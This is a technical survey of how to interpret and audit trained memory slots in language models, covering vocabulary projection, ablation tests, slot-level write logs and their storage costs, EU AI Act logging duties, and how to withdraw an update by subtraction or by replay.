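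Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network a memory of numbers in *Neural Turing Machines*. In most of their experiments it had 128 rows of 20 numbers. At each step the network chooses a write weight w for every row, along with a vector e to erase and a vector a to add, and each row M becomes

M(1 − we) + wa

The rows are not readable as text, but the weights show where the network wrote and read. When it learned to copy a random sequence, plots of the weights showed it writing to one row after another, then returning to the starting row and reading the same rows in order. An observer could check the procedure without knowing what any row meant.

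In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) split each memory entry into a key, used to find the entry, and a value, which holds its content. For a database of films, the key was a film and a relation, such as "*Blade Runner*, directed by", and the value was the answer, "Ridley Scott". For ordinary text, the key was a short window of words around a name and the value was the name. An observer can therefore check separately whether the system found the right entry and whether the entry held the right answer. The split also improved accuracy on film questions answered from Wikipedia articles, to 76.2% from 69.9% for a memory network without it.

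Text slots are easier to read than trained vectors because their meaning does not depend on the model. The numbers in a trained value can be interpreted only through the layers that process them. For example, in a layer without a gate, rotating every value vector and building the opposite rotation into the matrix applied to them would change the stored numbers without changing the model's answers.

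### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues, who treat the rows of the feed-forward layer as keys and values, also tried to interpret those rows. They picked ten keys at random from each of the model's 16 layers. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly, and human readers described what the texts had in common. The readers found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to particular words, and keys in layers 10 to 16 more often to topics.

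To read a value, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. This step, called vocabulary projection, produces a ranked list of words. They then checked whether the top word on a value's list was the next word in the text that activated its key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the top word still failed to match more than 96% of the time, so it is a poor guide to what the model will write. The 100 values that favoured one word most heavily did better, with 46 matching the next word in at least one of their key's 50 strongest texts.

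Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) explained why the projection makes sense in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. If a key has activation m and its value is v, the layer adds mv to the hidden state. The score of a word with output vector e_w then changes by m(e_w·v). Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the word's probability is multiplied by

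exp(m(e_w·v))

Each value therefore raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others, and the activation sets by how much. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also tested their readings by changing the model. They increased the activations of a small set of values in GPT-2 whose words suggested safe or polite language, and the toxicity of the model's text fell by almost half.

Later studies confirmed that single pairs can matter for single facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked in BERT for the few keys most responsible for each fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found feed-forward pairs nearly as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders,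 extra networks trained to split a model's internal state into more readable parts. The formula is now standard background. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses it to study how models do arithmetic.

Other researchers dispute what such readings mean. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that key-value pairs store patterns of wording rather than facts, since the same methods also find and alter pairs that control grammar. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing which layer appears to hold a fact is almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) also showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the texts that activate a unit most strongly can suggest a clear concept in one collection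 of text and a different concept in another.

*MemoryLLM* (2026) changes the design to make slots easier to read. Its feed-forward layers work as a lookup on individual tokens, so a researcher can compute which keys each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary uses. Grouping the tokens by their keys gave well-separated clusters in all 24 layers of a model with a billion weights, though the separation was slightly weaker in some middle layers.

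### Four steps for a trained slot

The same methods carry over to a memory layer, with some additions:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and list the inputs that read the slot.
2. Project the slot's value onto the vocabulary.
3. If an update changed the slot, project the difference between the new value and the old one.
4. Set the slot to zero, or restore its old value, and see whether the model's answers change.

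The first step is easier than in a feed-forward layer because the model reads only a few slots per token, so it never reads a given slot on most inputs. The operator should examine each head separately. In the design of Lample and colleagues, the heads share values but have their own half-keys, so one slot can have four keys and respond to four unrelated kinds of text. The collection should also include text that the model writes itself. Cai and colleagues report that after EngramEdit's updates, a model reasoning in writing reached nearly three times the strongest baseline's accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-step questions, probably because its own words led it to some of the edited rows.

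The second step takes more work in current memory layers. In Memory+, the version by Berges and colleagues, a value passes through a gate g, computed from the input, and a matrix W₂ before it enters the hidden state. If the model reads slot i with weight s_i, the slot's direct effect on the score of word w is

s_i (v_i ⊙ g)ᵀW₂e_w

Because g depends on the input, the slot's word list also varies with the input. An operator can compute the list for each of the texts found in the first step and see which words recur. The formula also leaves out what later layers do with the slot's contribution.

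The third step requires a saved copy of the old value. The difference between the new and old values shows what an update added, whereas the full value also contains whatever earlier training put there. Differences within one update tend to look alike. If a lookup returns y = Σ s_i v_i and L is the training error, the gradient for slot i is s_i ∂L/∂y, so one step of plain SGD on one token moves every selected slot of that lookup in the same direction, by different amounts. Projecting the changes of 25 such slots would give the same word list 25 times. A real batch contains many tokens, so its slots receive different mixtures of these directions, but 25 similar lists are still not 25 independent pieces of evidence.

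The fourth step tests whether the slot affects an answer. *AI Engram* (2026), which looks for the part of a network's ordinary weights that holds a given concept, requires that removing the part removes the concept and that inserting it adds the concept. For a slot, the insertion test means copying the updated value into a model that never received the update.

Restoring a slot's old value shows what the update did, while setting the slot to zero also removes what the slot contributed before the update.

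### An illustrative example

The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out every part of the model except one lookup. Suppose a value holds three numbers, the scores it adds for the words "Scholz", "Merz" and "Berlin". In a real model, an operator would get these scores by projection.

Given the prompt "The chancellor of Germany is", the model reads slot A with weight 0.6 and slot B with weight 0.4. Given "The capital of Germany is", it reads slots B and C with weight 0.5 each. Slot A holds (2, 0, 2.5), slot B holds (5, 1, 4), and slot C holds (0, 0, 8). An update meant to correct the model's answer about the chancellor changes slot B to (1, 15, 4).

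Projecting the change gives −4 for "Scholz", +14 for "Merz" and 0 for "Berlin". This looks like exactly the intended correction. The fourth step gives a different picture:

| Slot B | Chancellor: scores for Scholz, Merz, Berlin | Answer | Capital: scores for Scholz, Merz, Berlin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the update | 1.6, 6.0, 3.1 | Merz | 0.5, 7.5, 6.0 | Merz |
| Old value restored | 3.2, 0.4, 3.1 | Scholz | 2.5, 0.5, 6.0 | Berlin |
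| Set to zero | 1.2, 0, 1.5 | Berlin | 0, 0, 4.0 | Berlin |

The update corrected the model's answer about the chancellor but made its answer about the capital wrong. The word list did not show this because the slot's score for "Berlin" did not change. The list of inputs from the first step would have shown that the model reads slot B for both sentences. Zeroing the slot makes the model name Berlin as chancellor, which is neither the old answer nor the new one, because slot B also held part of the old answer.

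### Which questions fall inside a GRACE key

A GRACE codebook is easier to inspect than a memory layer because each entry applies alone and the codebook keeps the intended answer beside the trained value. It is still unclear from inspection how widely each entry applies. To measure this, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited a small T5 model with 1,000 questions and held out other rewordings of those questions. After every edit, they ran all the held-out rewordings through the model and recorded which key's radius each one fell inside, if any.

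They then scored the answers to the rewordings that each key had matched. The scores were high, so a rewording that matched a key usually matched the right one. Most failures came from rewordings that matched no key, as usually happens when the starting radius is small.

Larger starting radii caused the opposite problem, with some keys capturing questions about other facts. The researchers inferred this because those keys held far more rewordings than an edited question really had on average. As the codebook grew, the number of captured rewordings stayed steady for some keys and varied widely for others, since each new edit can expand or shrink neighbouring keys. Some entries may therefore cover more or fewer questions a few hundred edits after an operator inspects them.

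The test measures coverage well, but it used only rewordings of questions from the same set. To see whether a key captures ordinary user questions, an operator would have to run a sample of real ones through the codebook in the same way.

### Readings of memory tables in 2025 and 2026

Few published studies have tried to read what the slots of a memory layer store. Lin and colleagues studied which slots their model reads for a fact and found that one fact involves hundreds, but they did not examine what the values contain. Most recent evidence comes from memories that a model writes while in use, or from tables whose rows are selected by the input words.

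Zhao and Jones give the most direct reading of what slots store. Their fast-weight memory changes as the model processes a document. They hid several identification codes, each with a six-digit number, in a 4,000-token story and asked the model for one of the numbers. Two memory layers each read eight slots for every digit. For each slot, the researchers displayed the text the model was processing when it last wrote to that slot.

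When the model produced the first digit, 7 of the 16 slots pointed to the correct place in the story. Four others pointed to numbers from different codes, and five pointed to unrelated passages, such as one about a bottle of water. At the second digit, 13 of the 16 were correct. The model got the whole number right, so the correct slots together outweighed the wrong ones. This is one example, after the model had read the story four times, but it shows how slots could be traced to their sources. The researchers did this by following each write back to the tokens behind it, not by recovering text from the numbers in the slots. A memory layer that has finished ordinary training has no such record of its writes.

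In a second test, the researchers gave the model a Wikipedia article it had not seen in training, about their own company, Sakana AI. A gate controls how much the model relies on the memory for each token. In the upper layer, the gate opened mainly at unfamiliar names, such as those of the company's founders. In the lower layer, it stayed open for almost every token.

Cheng and colleagues also inspected gates, in a model with an Engram table. The gates opened at the ends of familiar phrases, such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way". But the model computes eight gate values for each token, and the researchers displayed those that best matched meaningful phrases, acknowledging that not all eight showed an understandable pattern. An open gate shows only that the model used the table's rows, not what they contributed.

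Checking the gates first can save an operator from reading rows that have no effect. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models that barely used their Engram-style tables. After the final stage of training, the average gate was at most 0.0141, and the table always changed the hidden state by less than 0.85% of the state's length. The report names two likely causes. Each table had only about 1.7 million rows, so frequent and rare phrases shared them, and the models' first layers could already combine neighbouring words without the table. A row in such a table may still produce a plausible word list, but removing the whole table would hardly change the model's output.

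In *STEM*, Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested stored vectors by swapping them. In some layers of their models, a table with one vector per token replaces the matrix that normally produces the keys' responses. With the prompt "Country: Spain. Capital:", they kept the text the same but replaced the vectors for the Spain token with Germany's. The model then wrote about Berlin instead of Madrid. Replacing the United States' vectors with California's produced a paragraph about Sacramento.

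Names often differ in their number of tokens, so the researchers tried several ways of matching them, including repeating tokens and dropping the less informative ones. Putting the average of the new name's vectors in every position worked surprisingly well. The demonstrations are good evidence that the vectors carry much of what the model knows about a country. They are weaker evidence of where a single fact is stored, because a swap replaces everything stored under the name. A swap that changed the model's answer for the capital from Madrid to Berlin would presumably also change its answer to a question about the country's climate.

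### Following one written fact through the model

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) is the closest match to the four-step procedure. Li trained small models with Engram tables, the largest with 1.2 billion weights, and wrote personal facts into them, such as the name of a user's doctor. Writing each fact changes about 16 rows, selected by the last words of a phrase that should prompt the answer.

Li measured what 16 such facts did inside the largest model. Writing a fact raised the gate at the end of the phrase from 0.02, nearly closed, to 0.99, while gates elsewhere in the sentence stayed near 0.04. The new row therefore both opens its own gate and supplies the content. The hidden state at that position changed almost exactly in the direction of the row's projected value, with a cosine of 0.999, and it did not change at any other position in the test sentences. In longer text, words after the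 phrase can still pick up the change through attention.

A row's value precisely describes what the memory layer adds, but it is less useful for predicting which word the model will produce. Li compared the rows with the output vector of the correct answer. Rows computed by a formula that directly targets that word had an alignment of 0.59. Rows trained by gradient steps had an alignment of only 0.16 to 0.18, yet they led to better recall of the facts.

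An operator who judged the rows by their projected words would therefore have preferred the ones that worked less well. The likely reason is that training adjusts a row until the whole model, including the layers above the table, gives the right answer. Those layers can turn a direction that resembles no particular word into the target word.

The table's depth matters for the same reason. When Li wrote the same facts into a table near the start of the network, with the same amount of training, recall fell from 100% to about 25% because many more layers then modified the table's output. Vocabulary projection has the same weakness at shallow layers, where the values Geva and colleagues examined almost never predicted the next word.

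### One fact in many slots, one slot for many facts

Removing slots one at a time can miss a fact that several slots share. Suppose slots D and E each raise the score of "Merz" enough for it to be the answer without the other. Setting either one to zero leaves the answer unchanged, so both look irrelevant. The answer changes only when both are set to zero. With 100 slots, there are far too many combinations to try. An operator can instead zero the slots in groups, starting with those that an update changed or those with the largest direct effect on the answer, until the answer changes. This finds one set of slots whose removal is enough to remove the answer, though it may not be the only set or the smallest.

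Sharing also works in the other direction, and it makes the change in a single slot hard to interpret. EngramEdit solves for the changes to all the affected rows together, and a small case shows the result. Suppose two updates correct Germany's chancellor and its president. The first reads the rows for "chancellor of Germany" and "of Germany", and the second reads those for "president of Germany" and "of Germany". Let b₁ and b₂ be the total changes that the two corrections need, and let each row have a penalty of 1. If the model simply adds the rows together, the best solution is:

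| Row | Change |
|---|---|
| "of Germany" | (b₁ + b₂)/4 |
| "chancellor of Germany" | (3b₁ − b₂)/8 |
| "president of Germany" | (3b₂ − b₁)/8 |

The shared row holds equal parts of both corrections. The row for "chancellor of Germany" also contains a negative trace of the president's correction, although the model does not read that row for the sentence about the president. The trace cancels the president's correction that the shared row adds. Projected onto the vocabulary, the chancellor row would appear to promote the chancellor's name and suppress the president's. Someone who read only this row might conclude that an update had tried to suppress the president's name, when its only purpose was to keep the two facts separate.

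An operator can avoid this particular mistake by adding the changes in the two rows that the model reads for the chancellor sentence. The sum is (5b₁ + b₂)/8, which is mostly the intended correction. With learned addresses, the change in each slot would have to be multiplied by the weight with which the model read that slot. It therefore makes more sense to project the combined change for a given sentence than the change in a single slot.

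Such a sum still describes only the memory layer's own contribution. Li's trained rows show that a row can match the answer word only weakly and still have a strong effect, so a harmless-looking word list is no evidence that a slot is harmless. This is a problem for anyone searching a memory for malicious edits. Changing the slots and then running questions that make the model read them gives better evidence.

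## Recording which update changed which slot

An operator cannot tell from a slot's numbers which text they came from or how many updates shaped them. To find out later, the operator needs a write log, to which the training program adds an entry with every update. The program already has most of the data. In the code that Goyal and colleagues describe, the program counts how often each batch reads each slot and builds a mask of the slots it will change, but uses both only within that training step. Saving the mask as a list of 500 slot numbers would take about two kilobytes.

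### What each entry holds

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | A number unique to the update, and the moment of the change | Puts several updates to one slot in order |
| Source | The exact training batch, or its fingerprint | Links the change to a text |
| Approver | The person or system that allowed the update | Gives the operator someone to ask, and exposes updates that nobody approved |
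| Slots changed | Their positions in the table | Makes the update enumerable |
| Old and new values | The numbers before and after | Lets the operator restore a slot and measure what the update added |
| Optimizer settings | The optimizer, learning rate and number of steps | Lets the operator repeat the update, and warns that unselected slots may have moved |
| Selection data | The scoring rule, t and the background counts | Explains why the program chose these slots |
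| Model version | A fingerprint of the keys, query network and other weights | Fixes what a slot number refers to |

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different number. It takes 32 bytes and lets an operator confirm that a text is the one the program trained on, but nobody can recover the text from it. An operator who keeps the text itself in the log can also search it for a name and find the slots that the matching updates changed, though the log then contains any personal data in the text. The recorded source has to include machine-written paraphrases, because the program chooses slots based on the sentences in the batch, not the original statement.

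Lin and colleagues rank slots for a whole batch at a time. In their tests, each batch held one fact or one passage, so each list of slots belonged to one source. If a deployed system put ten corrections in one batch, the log would have a single list for all ten. Ranking slots separately for each sequence, which they suggest as future work, might avoid this.

The background counts never change during fine-tuning, and Lin and colleagues store them with the model's weights. A log can therefore keep one copy, about 2 MB for a million slots, and refer to it by fingerprint. It still has to record which counts and scoring rule the program used, because the same sentence can change different slots if either is different. Goyal and colleagues, for example, computed their counts from at most 200 background texts, and one setting in their trainer switches the scoring from TF-IDF to KL divergence.

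A log can omit the new values and halve its size, because a slot's new value is also the old value in that slot's next entry, or the current value in the table if there is no later entry. A fingerprint of the new values is still worth keeping, because a mismatch with the old values in the next entry means something changed the slot without a record, as AdamW's momentum and weight decay can do.

Storing a slot's old value is a safer way to undo an update than storing the difference, because floating-point arithmetic rounds. In an extreme case, a slot holds 0.1 and an update adds 100. The float16 format rounds the sum to 100.125, so subtracting 100 gives 0.125 instead of 0.1.

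### How much space the log takes

A value of 1,024 numbers takes about 2 KB at 2 bytes per number, so the whole table of a million slots takes about 2 GB. The sizes below count only the old values. The first two rows use the settings of Lin and colleagues, and the third assumes training all 1.3 billion weights of their model on the passages. The last row is for a GRACE edit in a model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

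| Kind of update | Per step or edit | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, t = 500 | 1 MB | 1,000 | 1 GB |
| One passage, t = 10,000 | 20 MB | 1,824 | 37 GB |
| One passage, all weights | 2.6 GB | 1,824 | 4.7 TB |
| One codebook edit | 16 KB | 1,000 | 16 MB |

The codebook figure covers the whole entry, which has 4,096 numbers for the key, 4,096 for the value and one for the radius. The entry already records what the edit added, so the log needs only the source, the approver and any change to the radii of neighbouring entries.

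The log for the passages is about 18 times as large as the table, because the run selects each slot 18 times on average and the log saves the slot's value each time. The slot numbers alone, at 4 bytes each, take only 73 MB for the whole run. An operator can therefore record which slots each update changed, even if saving their contents would take too much storage.

The alternative is to take periodic snapshots of the whole table and keep the source texts. Snapshots make little sense for single facts, since the full log of 1,000 facts is half the size of one snapshot. For passages, a snapshot every 100 steps takes as much space as the full log. With a snapshot every 500 steps, the operator needs four, which take about 8 GB. The training batches add about 0.24 GB, with 64 sequences of 512 tokens per batch and 4 bytes per token.

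To recover the table as it stood before a given step, the operator then has to load the last snapshot before that step and repeat up to 499 steps in their original order. With one memory layer, the repeated run should choose the same slots, but the values may differ slightly because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. An operator who keeps a full log can also use snapshots to check it. If applying the logged changes to one snapshot does not produce the next, the log is incomplete.

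### From an update to its slots, and from an answer to its updates

To find which slots an update changed, the operator only has to read the update's entry. Tracing an answer back to the updates behind it requires a second index, which lists the updates that changed each slot. The operator runs the model over the question and answer, records which slots each token reads and with what weights, and looks up those slots in the index.

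The system doesn't need to save these reads when it answers. At 128 reads per token and 6 bytes for each pair of slot number and weight, they would take about 770 bytes per token, compared with 4 for the token itself. If the model has one memory layer, the operator can recompute them from the saved text, because new values never change which slots the model reads for that text. If it has several memory layers, the operator also needs the table as it was when the model answered.

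The list of candidate updates can be long. If slots were read and written at random, an update to 500 slots in a million would have about a 6% chance of changing at least one of the 128 slots that a token reads. After 1,000 such updates, a single token would have about 62 candidates. After the 1,824 passages, which change 10,000 slots each, it would have about 1,300. Real slot use is not random, and the scoring rule avoids slots that many texts read, so an unrelated sentence should have fewer candidates.

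The saved values help to narrow the list. Let s_i be the weight with which a token reads slot i, v_i⁰ the slot's value before any update, and d_{i,u} the change that update u made to it. Since the lookup adds up weighted values, its output splits into

y = Σ_i s_i v_i⁰ + Σ_u c_u, where c_u = Σ_i s_i d_{i,u}

The vector c_u is update u's contribution to the memory layer's output. In a model with one memory layer, this split is exact apart from rounding, because the updates do not change the weights s_i. An operator can rank the candidate updates by the length of c_u, or project each c_u onto the vocabulary to see which words score highest. The split does not carry through the layers above, however, because they transform the sum as a whole.

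### Many writers to one slot

Even an exact split can mislead about which update is responsible. In the following invented example, a single slot sets the model's score for "Merz" over "Scholz", and the model answers "Merz" whenever the score is positive.

| Update | Source | Change | Lead of "Merz" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original training | | −2 |
| 1 | News report on the new chancellor | +3 | 1 |
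| 2 | Second report on the same event | +2 | 3 |
| 3 | Article on Scholz's time in office | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Removing update 1 leaves −0.5, and the answer returns to "Scholz", while removing update 2 leaves 0.5, and the answer stays "Merz". The first report therefore appears responsible and the second irrelevant, although both contained the same fact.

The difference comes from their order. Training changes the weights less when the model already favours the right answer, so the second report changed them less. Without the first report, the second would probably have added about 3 itself, and the model would still answer "Merz". The log records each update's effect on the model at the time, which differs from the effect the update would have had alone. This also makes it harder to use the log to undo a single update.

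An operator can reduce the problem by grouping updates about the same fact and adding up their contributions, which gives 5 for the two reports together. This requires the source texts, since the slot numbers don't show that two updates concern the same event. Some methods make credit harder to assign even before anything is logged. When EngramEdit solves for many edits together, the change to a shared row can be credited only to the whole group.

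### An editing system that keeps records

The closest published system to a write log is *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024), which works on ordinary weights and codebooks. It combines a language model with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples such as (USA, president, Biden). A small model turns a user's request into a triple, and the system checks the graph for an older fact with the same subject and relation. If it finds one, it retrieves the stored record of the old edit, removes that edit from the model and then writes the new fact.

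The system gives each edit a unique key. For ROME and similar methods, it stores the edited layers' old weights and the change made to them, and for GRACE it stores hidden states. When three users in turn changed the same fact in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, the version built on MEMIT had higher locality than MEMIT alone (0.983 against 0.328) but lower reliability (0.832 against 0.987).

Zhang and colleagues call the storage negligible beside the 30 GB of graphics memory that editing needs, which is true of one edit but less so of many. The matrix that ROME changes in GPT-J has 67 million numbers, so the old weights and the difference take about 270 MB per edit, or 270 GB for 1,000 edits. A ROME edit adds the product of two vectors to the matrix, so storing only those vectors would take about 40 KB per edit.

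The record also lacks several fields that an audit would need. Its key comes from the fact and the edit's parameters, and the published description doesn't mention a source document or an approver. Zhang and colleagues describe the system as a prototype with rudimentary security.

### Signed files and provenance standards

Current standards for AI models record the history of whole files. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore, a project for signing software, announced version 1.0 of a model-signing tool it developed with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the verifier checks the signature, recomputes the fingerprints of the model's files and compares them with the signed ones. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that allows additions but no changes. In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025)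 published a specification intended to make such signatures work across vendors' tools.

Changing one slot changes the fingerprint of the file that contains the table, but the new fingerprint doesn't show which slot changed or why. An operator could get finer detail by building a tree of fingerprints, with one for each slot, one for each pair of those, and so on up to a single fingerprint for the whole table. For a million slots, the tree would have about 20 levels and take up about 64 MB. Changing one slot would then require recomputing only about 20 fingerprints, and the operator could sign the top one after each update.

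Other standards describe where a file came from. SLSA covers how developers produce and build software. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a system designed for photographs and video to training datasets and models, with sections on fine-tuning and versions. Adoption for models is still limited. A conference talk that OpenSSF (2026) announced for October described AI models as outside established provenance frameworks. The gaps it listed included unsigned models and pipeline histories that someone could alter unnoticed.

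No deployed model is known to publish a slot-level write log, though companies may keep such logs internally. With an open model, anyone can compare the memory tables of two successive releases to find which rows changed, but this does not show the sources or order of the updates, or any change that a later update reversed.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. A general chatbot would not normally qualify, even if it gets facts wrong. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and "substantial modifications", meaning changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

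These duties do not apply yet. Under a regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether a long series of small slot updates would count as a significant design change.

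Article 12 does not mention slots or weights. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The institute also links the requirement to tracing a model back to its training data. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. A model version identifies only the release that produced an answer, and that release may contain thousands of updates.

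A write log may fit better under the separate duty to have written procedures for managing modifications to a high-risk system, which applies to providers under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A log of which slots changed, the source of each change and who approved it would help a provider show that an update stayed within the changes planned for in the original assessment.

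The 2024 text published by the Council of the EU requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Six months is too short for a write log, because a changed slot affects answers for as long as the model is in use.

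## Undoing one update when slots are shared

An operator with a full write log can return a memory table to any earlier state. Removing one update while keeping later ones is harder, because the later updates may have changed the same slots, and the training program computed them with the unwanted update in place.

### Three ways to withdraw an update

Suppose an operator learns that an update from last month came from a false report. There are three ways to withdraw it:

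1. Delete the update's entry, if it has one of its own, as in a codebook or a datastore.
2. Subtract from each slot the change that the log records for that update.
3. Load a snapshot of the table from before the update, then replay every later update in its original order, leaving out the unwanted one.

Restoring the logged old values is the simplest way to undo an update, but it also erases any later changes to the same slots, so it is safe only for slots that have not changed since. Deleting slots does not suit a memory layer, because each update alters hundreds of slots that already held useful information. For trained slots, the choice is usually between subtraction and replay.

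### Why subtraction leaves a trace

In a simple example, one slot holds a single number that starts at 0. Each update's gradient step moves the number halfway to that update's target. Update 1 has a target of 10 and update 2 has a target of 8. The number goes from 0 to 5 and then to 6.5, so the log records changes of +5 and +1.5. The operator then withdraws update 1.

| Procedure | Number in the slot |
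|---|---|
| Put back the value from before update 1 | 0 |
| Subtract update 1's change | 1.5 |
| Restore the snapshot and replay update 2 | 4 |

Replay gives the right result, 4, because update 2 would have moved the number from 0 to 4 without update 1. Subtraction gives 1.5 because the number was already 5 when update 2 ran, so update 2 moved it only 1.5 towards 8. Restoring the value from before update 1 removes both updates.

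The size of the error follows from the gradient step. Let η be the learning rate, d₁ the change made by update 1, and H the second derivative of update 2's error with respect to the slot's value, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the value moves. Then, approximately,

value after subtraction − value after replay = −ηHd₁

In the example this is −0.5 × 1 × 5 = −2.5. If update 2 had contradicted update 1, with a target of −8, subtraction would give −6.5 and replay would give −4. Subtracting an update therefore leaves too little of a later update that agreed with it and too much of one that contradicted it.

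Replay has to follow the original order. With the two updates swapped, the number would go from 0 to 4 and end at 7 instead of 6.5. Order can matter even in memories that do not learn by gradient steps. *Towards Version-aware Operations and Transaction Memories for Multi-layer MeMo* (2026) treats an update to such a memory as an ordered list of "memorize" and "forget" operations, and notes that the order matters when later edits depend on text that earlier ones created.

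Two updates can also interfere without changing the same slot. Suppose the model adds up the numbers in slots A and B, update 1 trains only A, and update 2 trains only B, with the same targets as before. A becomes 5 and B becomes 1.5. The operator can return A to exactly 0, but B stays at 1.5. Without update 1, B would have reached 4, because the model also read slot A while training on update 2's text.

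With one memory layer and plain SGD, restoring the old values therefore gives an exact result only if no later training batch read any slot the withdrawn update changed. Lin and colleagues estimate that a batch reads roughly 1,000 to 100,000 slots. If slots were read at random, a later batch that reads 10,000 of a million would have a 99% chance of reading at least one of 500 changed slots. Many of these reads carry little weight, so the remaining effect of the withdrawn update may be too small to change any answer.

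### Replaying only part of the history

In the single-fact test by Lin and colleagues, each fact took one gradient step, so withdrawing the first of 1,000 facts would mean repeating the 999 later steps. A program could skip some of them by keeping a list of slots whose values differ from the original history, starting with the slots the withdrawn update changed. It would go through the later updates in order. If an update's batch read none of the listed slots, the program would copy that update's new values from the log. Otherwise, it would repeat the gradient step and add the slots that the step changes to the list.

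With one memory layer and plain SGD, this gives the same table as a full replay, apart from rounding. It does not work with AdamW, whose momentum carries the effect of one update into the next. The saving shrinks as the list grows, and the list would grow quickly if batches read tens of thousands of slots.

Replay requires the training texts, so a log of only their fingerprints is not enough. Replay can also leave traces of the withdrawn fact if the updated model wrote the paraphrases for later updates, because those paraphrases may reflect that fact.

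### A memory in which subtraction is exact

Subtracting a write undoes it exactly if its size does not depend on what the memory already holds. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) stores edits beside a frozen language model in a correlation matrix memory. To store a key k and a value v, this memory adds βkvᵀ to a matrix, where β is a fixed strength. Each product depends only on its own key and value, so edits can arrive in any order and subtracting one product removes exactly that edit.

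Deletion still changes what the memory returns for other keys. A lookup with key k_j returns a little of every value whose key resembles k_j, so deleting edit m changes the result by −β(k_j·k_m)v_m. Abdulla and colleagues measured this in a memory of 1,024 associations, with artificial keys that imitated related sentences. A deletion changed the typical result for another key by 1.8%, and the result for the most similar key by 16.1% on average. For every remaining key, the stored value nearest to the result was still the right one.

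These shifts move the other results to where they would have been without the deleted edit, so they are not damage. An operator may still want the remaining edits to behave exactly as they do now. When keys resemble each other, no procedure can both preserve that behavior and remove every effect of the deleted edit.

Writes that can be subtracted exactly interfere with each other, because no write corrects for the others. With keys of 1,024 numbers, the average interference reached a modest limit after 257 unrelated associations but after only 58 related ones. The limit is strict, since the memory still returned the right value 99.5% of the time with 4,096 related associations. Gradient training accounts for what the model already stores, which reduces interference but makes each update depend on earlier ones.

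### How often later updates rewrite a slot

Suppose each update changes 500 slots picked at random from a million. The probability that one later update leaves a given slot unchanged is 0.9995, and the probability that 1,000 later updates all do is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. After 1,000 later updates, about 197 of an update's 500 slots (39%) hold newer values. The table applies the same calculation to settings researchers have used.

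| Setting | Slots changed per step | Slots shared with the next step, on average | Rewritten after 100 steps | Rewritten after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, Lin and colleagues | 500 of 1 million | 0.25 | 5% | 39% |
| Passages, Lin and colleagues | 10,000 of 1 million | 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Exam questions, Gupta and colleagues | 512 of 16,384 in each layer | 16 | 96% | Practically all |

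By the end of the 1,824 passages, later steps would have rewritten practically every slot that the first passage changed.

These percentages are for single slots. To undo an update by putting back the old values, an operator needs all of its slots to be untouched, which stops being true much sooner. With 500 slots per update, the next update has a 22% chance of sharing at least one slot with the unwanted one. After ten updates, the chance that at least one of them shares a slot with it is 92%.

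### Why real slot use is more concentrated

Random choice is the most favourable assumption. Lample and colleagues measured how evenly their models used a memory table in two ways. One is the share of slots that a test text reads at all. The other is the distance from perfectly even use:

imbalance = ln N + Σ z_i ln z_i

Here N is the number of slots and z_i is slot i's share of all the reading weight. The result is 0 if every slot gets the same share, and 0.51 if a tenth of the slots get half of the weight.

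On the test text, their six-layer model with a million slots used only 25.8% of the table, or 80.3% after batch normalization. If updates could reach only those slots, 1,000 later updates of 500 slots each would rewrite about 85% of an earlier update's slots without batch normalization and 45% with it, compared with 39% if updates were spread evenly over the whole table. Uneven use of the reachable slots raises the share further. Even with the whole table reachable, if 100,000 of the million slots received half of all writes, 1,000 later updates would rewrite 58% of an earlier update's slots.

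These estimates combine measurements of slot reads on ordinary text with an assumption about slot writes. None of the papers on sparse memory fine-tuning reports how often different updates changed the same slot.

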